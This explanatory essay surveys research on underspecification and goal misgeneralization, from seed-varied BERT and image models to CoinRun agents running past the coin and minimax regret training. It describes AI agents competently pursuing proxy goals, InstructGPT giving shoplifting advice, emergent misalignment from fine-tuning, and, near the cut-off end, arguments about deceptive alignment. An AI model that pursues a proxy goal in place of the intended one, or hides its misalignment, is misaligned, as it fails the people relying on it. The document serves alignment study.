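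Their simplest example is forecasting an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person infects β others a day while almost everyone is still susceptible, and stays infectious for D days on average. Early infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D a day, and early case counts determine only this rate. The rate is 0.2 both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 (0.3 − 0.1) and when β = 0.7 and D = 2 (0.7 − 0.5). But at the epidemic's peak, about 30% of the population is ill in the first case and under 5% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to early cases, the forecast depended on the value of D at which they started the search. Epidemiologists address this by using other information, such as data on the course of the infection in patients, to help determine D.

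They also analyse a simplified neural network whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. Two large networks with different random numbers have the same error on ordinary inputs. But someone who knows one network's random numbers can choose a small shift in the inputs that roughly triples that network's error and barely affects the other's.

### Retraining systems built for practical use

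D'Amour and colleagues then applied the design to the kinds of systems that companies and hospitals use. They looked for three signs of underspecification: scores that varied more on the stress test than on the standard test, a weak correlation between the two scores, and differences too systematic to be explained by the chance selection of test items.

| Task | What changed between runs | Standard test | Stress test |
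|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the object in a photograph | Seed (50 networks) | 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points | Heavily pixelated photographs: 19.7% correct, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points |
| Scoring how similar two sentences are | Seeds in pretraining and fine-tuning (100 networks) | Correlation with human scores of 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation of gender associations with employment statistics: 0.3 to 0.7 |
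| Working out whom a pronoun refers to | Seeds in pretraining and fine-tuning (100 networks) | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | Correlation of gender associations with employment statistics: 0.26 to 0.51 |
| Predicting eye pressure from genes | Choice among near-duplicate genetic variants (1,000 linear models) | Similar errors for British people | Much more varied errors for other people |

The problem persisted in image recognition even with a much larger network that was first trained on far more photographs. This network scored 86.2% on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On photographs with altered contrast, the standard deviation across 30 fine-tunings was 1.9 points.

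The gender test for sentence similarity uses sets of sentences such as "a woman is walking", "a man is walking" and "a doctor is walking". A network that ignored gender would rate the doctor sentence as equally similar to the other two. The networks' ratings tended to follow the share of women in each profession, and how closely depended on the seed. Accuracy on the main task was only weakly related to how closely the ratings followed that share, so a network could do the task well without strong stereotypes.

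Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease from images differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. Their accuracy varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test. Two of the copies gave almost equally reliable probabilities for the four camera types in the training data, but not for the unseen fifth type. The evidence from a similar network for skin conditions is weaker, because although accuracy varied between copies within several skin types, the small number of test images could plausibly explain the variation in all except one.

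The health-records case is about why a model makes its predictions. Researchers trained fifteen networks to predict kidney injury from hospital records, varying the random seed and using three network designs. On the standard test, the networks scored between 34.6 and 36.6 out of 100. The researchers then shifted the times in the records and removed laboratory tests not needed for the diagnosis. All the networks did worse, and their scores varied more. Two networks that differed only in seed mostly changed their decisions at different moments and for different patients.

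### A hundred copies of one language model

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned Google's language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs all started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the initial weights of a small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

A copy can do well on the standard test with a shortcut, which is to answer "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. The shortcut fails for "The doctor visited the lawyer", because it does not follow that the lawyer visited the doctor. A second test contains many sentence pairs that separate this shortcut from a grasp of syntax:

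| Sentence pairs | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| Same words, and the second sentence does follow | 93% | 98% |
| Subject and object swapped, as with the doctor and the lawyer | 0% | 66% |
| "The tourist by the manager saw the artists", then "The artists saw the manager" | 4% | 76% |
| "The student was stopped by the doctor", then "The student stopped the doctor" | 0% | 4% |

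Every copy accepted nearly all the pairs where the second sentence does follow, so the best copies did not succeed just by answering "no" more often. Even the best copies were only modestly better than chance (50%). Copies can also agree closely and still be wrong, as when all 100 failed on the passive sentences in the last row.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different parameter settings fit the training data equally well, so small details determine which one a run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) partly supports this, reporting that the copies that use syntax and the copies that rely on word overlap lie in separate basins, or low-error regions of parameter settings. McCoy and colleagues had held BERT's pretraining fixed, and they expected more variation if it were repeated. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained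 five copies of a larger BERT and found systematic differences between them on the same kind of test, even after fine-tuning.

The percentages come from small language models that have long been out of date, so we can't use them to judge how well current models handle syntax.

### Solutions that ordinary training never returns

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, deliberately searched for different solutions instead of relying on chance to produce them. They built collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In training, all four pictures agreed with the label, so a network could learn to predict the label from any of them. In each of four tests, only one picture agreed with the label and the others were random.

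The researchers trained several networks at once and penalised them for relying on the same features. For each image, they calculated how much each network's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. The penalty was the squared cosine of the angle between two networks' vectors of these sensitivities, which is zero when the vectors are perpendicular. Used alone, this penalty mostly produced networks that each relied on a few isolated pixels, so a second penalty discouraged sensitivity to changes that do not occur in natural images.

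| Picture that still agrees with the label | Best of eight ordinary networks | Best of eight networks forced to differ | Network trained for that test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| House number | about 50% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Clothing | about 50% | 81.4% | 80.8% |
| Vehicle | about 50% | 67.4% | 68.6% |

All eight ordinary networks learned the digits, and none did better than chance on anything else, even though they started from different initial parameters. The forced networks show that the data also allowed other rules, but an experimenter who changed only the seed might have concluded that the data determined the rule.

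A held-out score doesn't show which of these rules the developers want. Held-out collages come from the same source as the training collages, so all four pictures agree with the label in them too. A high score shows that a network predicts well while the pictures agree, but not which picture will still matter when they disagree. A network that used only the vehicle would probably score below 70% on new collages because the vehicle pictures are hard to tell apart, while one that used the digit would score almost 100%. Developers who wanted a vehicle recogniser would therefore pick the wrong network if they chose the highest score.

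The same method found solutions that ordinary training did not find when the task was to detect tumours in real tissue images from hospitals that were not in the training data. Teney and colleagues retrained only the final layer of a trained network. With ordinary training, accuracy at the new hospitals was 68.4% and varied by only about 0.1 points between seeds. When they forced the final layers to differ, some did worse and some did better, and the best reached 81.6% on average. Accuracy at the new hospitals was not correlated with accuracy on held-out images from the training hospitals.

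Finding the best network required labelled images from the new hospitals, but not many. Accuracy on 1% of the available images (fewer than 1,000) was almost perfectly correlated with accuracy at the new hospitals overall. Choosing by a different stress test is less reliable. In the same experiment, the best networks for one set of new hospitals were typically not the best for another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares seeds by how often a network provably gives the same answer after any small change to the image. Seeds that scored well on one test set of handwritten digits also scored well on a second, with correlations of at least 96.6%, but for images of Mars the correlation fell as low as 31.1%.

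Teney and colleagues accept that held-out scores may still be a useful rule of thumb, because real data often have enough structure that models with better scores also tend to do better in other settings. But this helps little in choosing among models with equal scores.

### Using expert knowledge to choose

If several predictors fit equally well, developers can add requirements without losing accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues found early evidence of this in their kidney case, where a network trained without the time of day scored as well as one trained with it.

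Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) tested the idea more thoroughly in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, using the records of 85,432 prostate cancer patients. Their models used decision trees to predict whether a patient would be alive ten years after treatment. An ordinary model gave erratic answers, such as predicting better survival at some later stages of cancer than at earlier ones. After surveying five clinicians, they identified nine features, including age and stage, for which higher values should never improve predicted survival, and trained a second model that had to follow these rules. Both models scored 0.77 on a standard measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

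The researchers also retrained both models on samples of 100 to 8,000 patients, using 300 different samples of each size. With more than a few hundred patients, the two models were equally accurate. The difference between their predictions shrank as the samples grew, then levelled off above zero. Some of the difference in small samples was probably noise, but adding more patients of the same kind did not remove the rest. Rules that contradicted the clinicians' knowledge reduced accuracy, so the data did provide evidence against some alternatives. The records therefore partially identified the relationship, and the clinicians' rules served as identifying restrictions.

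This was a single case study, and the researchers changed the sample and the training rules as well as the seed. It shows that different predictors fit equally well, but not how often ordinary training would produce each one.

### Current language models

Most experiments with many seeds use small models because retraining large ones is expensive. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons of large fine-tuned models across several seeds are rare and that few researchers have studied how seeds affect these models' biases. The results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed.

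The clearest recent replication is *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), which studied language models that transcribe speech. Six models that differed only in their seed had word error rates within 0.04 percentage points of each other on recordings like those in training. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, their error rates spanned 8.57 points. For three seeds of a model about four times as large, the range was 0.06 points on recordings like those in training and 2.66 points on Common Voice.

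Seeds can also affect safety scores. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports results from fine-tuning each of several models five times on the same data. A small Llama model varied the most, with harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82. Some of that variation comes from randomness in how the model generates its answers, not from training.

Seeds affect some properties of a model more than others. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek with three different seeds. Scores varied more between seeds than between any of the data or training methods the researchers tried, but all three models reasoned entirely in Greek and at about the same length. In *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), models trained with three different seeds learned mostly the same grammatical patterns. On a scale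 from 0 to 1, the highest and lowest scores among the seeds differed by a median of 0.02, but by 0.16 or more in a tenth of the comparisons.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models pretrained with different seeds gave to the next fragment of text. Early in training, the models became less alike for a time, even though each was getting better at prediction. Larger models later grew more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. The trend with size is encouraging, but the largest models had only 410 million parameters, so it may not extend to the much larger models in use today. On rare words, the models they examined ended up further apart than before training, which suggests that agreement on common text is a poor predictor of agreement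 in unusual situations.

### How to interpret agreement and disagreement between seeds

Some of the spread in test scores comes from luck, since two equally good models that guess on a few hard questions can get different scores. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this luck from real differences between models by fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test, but an estimated 0.21 points on unlimited data of the same kind. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation reflected real differences between the fine-tuned models.

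Models with equal scores are also not always observationally equivalent. On average, two of the 100 BERT copies gave different answers to about 7% of the standard test. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes two fine-tuned models with identical scores that disagreed on 17 test items. Unlimited data of the same kind would include many such items, and their correct answers could rule out some of these models. Whether a procedure counts as underspecified therefore depends partly on how large a difference in score we ignore. The cheese examples are a stricter case because no number of them could distinguish thrift from patriotism.

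Once researchers have allowed for noise, the spread across seeds gives a lower bound on how much the fitting models can differ. Every high-scoring model that training returned is a fitting model, but there may be many others. D'Amour and colleagues therefore call their method a "conservative indicator". Developers also choose the optimiser, the learning rate and how many examples to process at once somewhat arbitrarily, and changing the seed does not vary these choices.

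Agreement is harder to interpret, because a few seeds can easily miss an uncommon outcome. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small language models with 80 seeds to turn statements into questions. The data mostly fitted both a rule based on sentence structure and a simpler rule based on word order. In several versions of the experiment, individual models applied the structural rule either almost always or almost never. If one run in ten learns the less common rule, there is a 59% chance that five runs will all learn the other rule. An experimenter would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the less common one.

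Even a thousand runs that agree would not show that the data determine the solution, because inductive bias may lead every run to the same one, as it did with the digits in the collages. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) concerns narrow fine-tuning that makes language models misbehave much more broadly. The researchers varied the learning schedule for one such fine-tuning, but found no strong runs that behaved clearly better and fitted the training data at least as well. This suggests that the misbehaviour is not just a result of the particular schedule, but it does not rule out a well-behaved model that fits the data equally well and that ordinary training never reaches. Models that behave alike can also work differently inside. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports that small language models trained with different seeds followed much the same course in learning to distinguish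 the meanings of ambiguous words, but that the components most important for this were in different layers.

Predictors that behave differently also do not necessarily have different goals. The speech models that made more mistakes on unfamiliar recordings were probably just worse at transcribing them. The BERT copies are a closer comparison, because many of them followed a recognisable rule that was not the intended one. But a classifier only labels its input, so its errors do not show what outcomes it would work towards if it could act. To show that the seed changed a learned goal, researchers would need to retrain agents with different seeds and find that they stay equally capable in a new situation but pursue different goals.

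## Experiments in which the training task fits two goals

Researchers can make a training task ambiguous on purpose. They pick an intended goal and a proxy goal, build training situations in which both goals lead to the same behaviour, and train an agent until it performs well. Then they test the agent in situations where the two goals lead to different behaviour and see which goal it follows. The agent shows goal misgeneralization only if it competently pursues the wrong goal, rather than getting stuck or wandering at random.

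### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels in which the player starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agents earned a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward function was correct. But during training, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level took the same actions. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, often skipping the coin. This happened with all ten random seeds.

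An agent that runs to the end of a level could be aiming for the wall or just moving right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time.

The agent's network also had a component called a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and helps train the component that picks the actions. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall, and the presence of a coin did not significantly change them. The two components had therefore learned different proxies. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

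Success rates can hide this failure, because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it on the way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later attempt to fix the problem, a standard agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels with moved coins, while a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The small difference may only reflect the standard agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in three other games:

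| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | The cheese is always in the upper right corner | The cheese can be anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a coloured object | The goal is a yellow line | The maze contains a red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Maze with keys and chests | There are twice as many chests as keys | There are twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

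In the last game, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so it was worth picking up every one. In the test, half the keys were useless, but the agent still made detours to get them. The corner of the screen showed pictures of the keys the agent was carrying, and sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach those pictures.

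The researchers also varied the share of CoinRun training levels that had a randomly placed coin. When only 2% of levels had one, the agents ran past the coin far less often, and larger shares reduced the failure further. Reducing the failure in the cheese maze took more variation. When the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the corner no longer predicted exactly where the cheese was.

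Langosco and colleagues proposed a way to tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill. They compare how likely the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how likely it would be if it were following a fixed rule without one. In a small grid world, the probability that an agent heading for the goal's old position was goal-directed was above 99.9%. For an agent that got lost when it started from a new square, the probability was 7%. The calculation requires a list of possible goals, which in the grid world were the squares, and it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

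The moved coin is still the standard illustration of goal misgeneralization, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it as its example. Later studies have mostly examined why agents learn one proxy rather than another and how to prevent misgeneralization.

### Colour, shape and a missing candidate

In the maze with the yellow gem, the agents' apparent preference for colour over shape may have come partly from the graphics. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents to investigate this preference in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They found that the game shrinks each image before passing it to the agent, which made lines disappear about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time.

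After removing that difference, they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which set the network's initial parameters and the particular training mazes. Most agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But when the test used a green line instead of a red one, many agents preferred the line while others still preferred the gem, and most agents navigated as well as before. So the same training procedure produced agents with equal skill but different goals, which the experiments on retrained classifiers could not show.

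The explanation seems to be how computers store colour. An image has red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red plus green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either the red or the green channel. If it uses the green channel, a green line looks the same to it as a yellow one, and a red line on a black background is invisible. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested agents with a red line and a green line on black backgrounds, about half chose the red line and half the green. An agent's choice between the two lines accounted for just over half of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

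The original experiment compared two candidate goals, colour and shape, and neither was quite right. "Go to whatever is bright in the green channel" predicts some of the agents' behaviour better, but few people would think to test it. Rare outcomes are also easy to miss. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was both highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

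Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, got the opposite result, with shape tending to matter more than colour and crosses mattering most. They trained agents to seek one object, or two different objects in turn, and then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 runs per pair in mazes that contained both objects. Nothing in the training required the agents to choose consistently between objects they had never seen together, but they mostly did. The researchers gave each object a score based on some of an agent's choices, and for about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

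Agents that had learned to seek one object still preferred its features after training on another. Brown and Young built a simple model of how such preferences develop, using ten numbers to describe each agent. They fitted the model only to agents trained on one object, but it also predicted the preferences of agents trained on two. This suggests that a goal can be fairly predictable even when the training data do not determine it, at least for one type of network in one type of maze. However, Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed, so the experiment does not show how much preferences would vary between runs that differ only in their seed.

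### An imitator and a language model

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues looked for the same failure in other kinds of systems. One agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each episode. A bot that knew the order often accompanied it in training, and the agent learned to follow the bot. The researchers then replaced the bot with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following, even though its input included the penalties it was receiving, and it scored far worse than an agent that moved at random. When they instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which lowered its score much less, so an agent that keeps its skills but has a wrong goal can do more harm than one that loses them.

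Their language-model case used Gopher, a long-outdated DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher learned the task from ten examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. In each example, a user asked for the value of an expression with exactly two unknown variables, such as j + o − 6, and the model asked for both values before answering. Gopher correctly handled new expressions with one or three unknowns. But when the user asked for 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was before answering 8. The written instructions told it to give the value once all the variables were known, but the examples also fitted the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

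Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples show that it can happen but are little evidence of how often it does. The case of the agent and the bot is stronger evidence on this point because it arose in a system that other researchers had built for another purpose.

### How rare distinguishing situations can be

A share of 2% was enough to make a large difference in CoinRun, but the experiment doesn't show why, or whether 2% would be enough elsewhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that relates this share to how well training optimises.

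A level is one layout of the environment, such as a maze with the walls, mouse and cheese in particular places. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short on the intended goal by more than a stated amount, C. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment.

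Suppose the total reward in any level is between 0 and 1, and a policy follows the proxy goal everywhere, even in distinguishing levels where this conflicts with the intended goal.

- In the non-distinguishing levels, it earns as much as the best policy does, so it loses nothing.
- In the distinguishing levels, the best policy earns at most 1 and this one earns at least 0, so it loses at most 1.
- Averaged over all of training, it therefore loses at most (1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α.

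Real training never finds the exact best policy. Suppose the optimiser may return any policy whose average loss is at most a tolerance ε (epsilon). If α is no larger than ε, training may return the policy that follows the proxy, even though in deployment that policy loses more than C in each distinguishing level, and so more than βC on average (Theorem 1).

For example, suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing and the tolerance is 0.02. The policy loses at most 0.01 on average in training, which is within the tolerance. If 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing and the policy loses more than 0.5 in each, it loses on average more than 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 of the available reward in deployment.

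A loss of 1 per level is the worst case. With a smaller loss, the policy can keep following the proxy when distinguishing levels make up a larger share of training. If it loses only 0.5 in each of these levels, it stays within a tolerance of 0.02 until they make up more than 4% of training. However, the theorem shows only that training may return such a policy. It leaves out inductive bias, which could make the intended goal much more likely, and nobody can determine ε from a real training run.

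### Minimising the largest regret

Ordinary training maximises average reward, which failures in rare levels reduce only slightly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study an alternative, minimax regret training, which aims to minimise a policy's largest regret across levels. A policy's regret in a level is the best return any policy could get there minus the return it actually gets.

Their Theorem 2 states that a policy within ε of this optimum loses at most ε in deployment, whatever the mix of levels. The policy can see which level it is in, so a single policy could act optimally in all of them, and the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of the optimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in every level, and so on average over any mix of levels. In the example, it would lose at most 0.02 in deployment, compared with more than 0.45 for the policy that ordinary training might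 return. The share α does not appear in the proof, so distinguishing levels only need to be among the levels that training could use.

The guarantee is weaker if the agent can't see everything that matters. Suppose two levels look identical, but the cheese is on the left in one and on the right in the other. No policy can do as well as possible in both, so some regret is unavoidable. Once a policy's largest regret is down to that amount, training no longer rewards improvement in other levels, even where the policy could avoid regret entirely.

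Maximising the lowest return instead works badly because in some mazes, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, so every policy gets zero return. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on the levels with the lowest returns, unsolvable mazes made up about 80% of the stored levels in most runs, and the agents did poorly even in ordinary mazes. Regret avoids this problem because it is zero wherever no policy could have done better.

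In practice, no one can search all possible levels for the largest regret, so the researchers use an adversary, a program that picks the training levels. It draws new levels from the ordinary training distribution, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps those with the highest estimates in a store of 4,096 training levels. An agent that always runs to the corner has high regret in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps using those mazes until the agent learns to go to the cheese. A more flexible adversary also edits the stored levels, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse, so it can turn one rare maze into many similar ones.

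### What happened in the grid worlds

The researchers compared these adversaries with ordinary training in three grid worlds based on the earlier games. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also tried training with none.

| Grid world | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels at which ordinary training succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
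| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

So the 2% that helped so much in CoinRun is not a general threshold. Below these shares, the agents still did well in levels where both goals led to the same behaviour, and they skilfully pursued the proxy in levels where the goals diverged.

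The adversaries usually did better. With the cheese in the corner, all of them produced agents that went to the cheese when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The best results came from the level-editing adversary when the researchers gave it the exact regret, which they could calculate because the mazes were small. With the exact regret, it worked in all three worlds at every share of distinguishing levels they tested above zero.

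Developers of larger systems could not calculate the exact regret, so the results with estimated regret are more relevant to them. In these experiments, the adversary treated the highest return the agent had achieved in a level as the best possible. With keys and chests, the editing adversary then did worse than ordinary training. Distinguishing levels of that game have few chests, so the agent rarely gets a high return by luck. The adversary therefore underestimates the best possible return, and with it the agent's regret, and passes over the levels the agent most needs. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, also found that existing estimates miss challenging levels. They propose a better estimate, developed to improve agents' performance in new environments generally.

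The simpler adversary also failed when distinguishing levels were too rare, because it can reuse only levels it has already drawn, and it seldom or never drew one of these. Some agents that did well overall still failed to collect the cheese at particular positions in the maze.

Ordinary training worked a little better when it ran longer. In the dish world, when 0.1% of the levels were distinguishing levels, agents gradually stopped going for the dish after 200 million steps. This fits the theorem if longer training lowers ε. When the share of distinguishing levels was smaller, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training achieved less than most of the adversaries did in 200 million.

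The dish world also shows how much inductive bias matters. The researchers included six copies of the dish's position in the agent's input and only one of the cheese's, to make the dish easier to learn. When they included only one copy of each, ordinary training was fairly reliable even when distinguishing levels were rare. The mazes and rewards were the same in both versions, and the extra copies gave the agent no new information, but they changed which goal it was likely to learn.

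### When distinguishing situations are rare or missing

When α is zero, training contains no evidence against the proxy. A policy that follows it gets a perfect score however many levels there are, so a more exact optimiser would find no loss to correct. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves a more general result. Suppose two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation, but in some new situation, pursuing one would score very badly on the other. Then a method that may return any capable agent that performs optimally in training may return one that pursues the wrong goal. The proof is that an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal everywhere also behaves optimally in training.

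The adversaries also needed levels that distinguish the two goals. When training included none, the editing adversary succeeded only if Abdel Sadek and colleagues let its edits create them, for example by moving the cheese to a random place. These edits supplied a different kind of data, as the theory of identification would require.

When α is above zero, the data can identify the intended goal, but only weakly. Someone reading the training records could see that the reward came from the cheese from just one maze with the cheese away from the corner. The training process, however, responds to average loss. If one level in 100,000 is distinguishing, ignoring the cheese raises the average loss by at most 0.00001, and collecting more levels in the same proportions does not change that figure. The developers have to raise the share of distinguishing levels or optimise more exactly. By contrast,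 when two environments satisfy the rank condition but differ so little that the reward is poorly measured, a large enough sample makes up for the small difference.

This can happen without anyone designing it into the reward. In another grid world, Shah and colleagues rewarded an agent for collecting apples and penalised it for being caught by monsters, which it could fend off by picking up shields. They trained it on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always around and shields were nearly always worth having. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, which left less time for apples. Its training data included evidence that shields earned no reward, but collecting them had rarely wasted time. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, did not make this mistake.

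With minimax regret training, developers don't need to know the proxy in advance. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that developers can train the model in situations that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, once the adversary has found them, and that the reward favours the intended goal there. Both assumptions hold in a maze, where a program can put the cheese anywhere and the reward always comes from the cheese. They are much harder to meet for a system that works with people.

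Building the situations is difficult because almost anything that stays constant in training could matter. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to schedule someone's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. The goal of booking restaurants would have led to the same bookings as the goal of arranging meetings the way the user prefers, and few developers would have thought to simulate a pandemic. An adversary can search only the situations its simulator can produce.

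Rewards can also be wrong in the situations where the goals differ. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when a user asked how to steal from a grocery store. Its training may have contained so few harmful questions that the goal of being informative and the goal of being informative only when harmless led to the same answers. But the people who rated its answers were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred answers like this one. Shah and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right. If the ratings were at fault, an adversary that sought out harmful questions would have given the model more practice at answering them.

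If developers cannot create situations before deployment that distinguish the two goals, the agent may still be able to learn from such situations afterwards. *CoinRun* describes an agent that kept learning in levels where the coin had been moved, without receiving any reward there, and came to seek the coin. An agent can also ask for help when it is unsure what to do. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), a CoinRun agent could ask an expert for its next action whenever it did not clearly prefer one action. This improved its results even when it asked very rarely. But it asked most often at the far right wall, where the coin had been in training, and hardly ever when it came across the coin in the middle of a level. An agent that has confidently learned the proxy may therefore run past the coin without asking and become unsure only at the end of the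 level.

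## Arguments about which fitting goal training selects

The cheese examples leave both thrift and patriotism in the identified set, but training returns a single model, so the choice between them depends on something other than the examples, namely inductive bias. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, gives the example of a network that learns to separate blue objects of one shape from red objects of another. Sorting by colour and sorting by shape both fit the training data perfectly, but according to Hubinger, the network always goes by colour when the colours are swapped.

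Nobody can run this test on AI systems that don't exist yet, so people have tried to work out from general principles which goals training will favour.

### Prior odds and ambiguous data

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the set of probabilities that someone gives to the hypotheses before seeing the data. The data then change the odds between two goals, A and B:

odds after the data = odds before the data × (probability of the data if A is right ÷ probability of the data if B is right).

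A learner might treat each training example as evidence about what the developers want, and start out thinking patriotism is 1,000 times as likely as thrift. Every cheese example is equally probable under both goals, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and after a million of them the odds are still 1,000 to 1.

Now the developers add an example in which the right answer is a cheap imported car. Suppose the people who write the examples follow the intended goal 95% of the time and slip the other 5%. This example is then 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19 times as probable if the developers want thrift as if they want patriotism. One such example brings the odds to 1,000 to 19, and a second to 1,000 to 361, which still favours patriotism. The third makes them 1,000 to 6,859, or about 7 to 1 for thrift. This assumes that the slips are independent. If one badly worded instruction could have caused all three answers,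 together they would be little more evidence for thrift than a single answer.

Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, points out that a proper prior always allows a Bayesian analysis, even when the data do not identify the answer, but that for some quantities the data leave the prior probabilities unchanged. When the data do identify the answer, people with different priors normally come to agree as the data accumulate. *Estimation Under Ambiguity* notes that under partial identification the effect of the prior never goes away.

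Ambiguous data can still change the probability of each remaining goal by ruling out others. Suppose the learner starts with 50% on patriotism, 10% on thrift and 40% on a liking for French products. The cheese examples rule out the liking for French products, which raises patriotism to 83% and thrift to 17%, but the ratio between them is still 5 to 1. Lewbel describes this pattern in general terms, with the data providing information about the identified set and the prior providing information about which possibilities within it are more likely. Kline and Tamer (2016), in *Bayesian inference in a class of partially identified models*, separate these two sources by drawing conclusions about the identified set without putting a prior on the unidentified quantity. A developer could similarly report which goals the data leave open separately from any opinion about which are likely.

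### Why training need not follow Bayes' rule

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that most reduces the error on a batch of examples. It doesn't store a list of possible goals and their probabilities.

Gradient descent gives rare evidence less weight than a Bayesian learner would, as it did in the grid worlds of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. Three examples that distinguish between the goals change a Bayesian learner's beliefs by the same amount whether they come alone or among a million ambiguous ones. But gradient descent responds to average error, which three examples in a million barely affect.

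Training can also move between solutions that fit equally well. Some networks reach zero error on their training data but do badly on new data, then improve on new data if training continues. Carlsmith, who has written at length about AI motivations, mentions one explanation, that the extra training gives the inductive biases more time to work. A strict Bayesian, by contrast, would learn nothing from going over the same examples again.

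Still, the Bayesian picture may be a decent approximation. Hubinger cites work by Mingard and colleagues, who found that the probability of gradient descent producing a particular solution is fairly similar to the probability that randomly drawn parameters produce it, given that they fit the data. If that holds generally, the distribution of random starting parameters acts as the prior, and the details of training hardly matter. Hubinger calls this low path dependence. Under high path dependence, small early events lead training runs to different solutions. Hubinger's evidence for this includes the BERT copies that scored alike on the standard test but differed greatly on syntax. In 2022 Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but thought both possible.

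Fine-tuning a language model starts from a network already trained on a great deal of text, rather than from random weights. Developers can therefore try to set the prior deliberately, for example by midtraining.

### The counting argument

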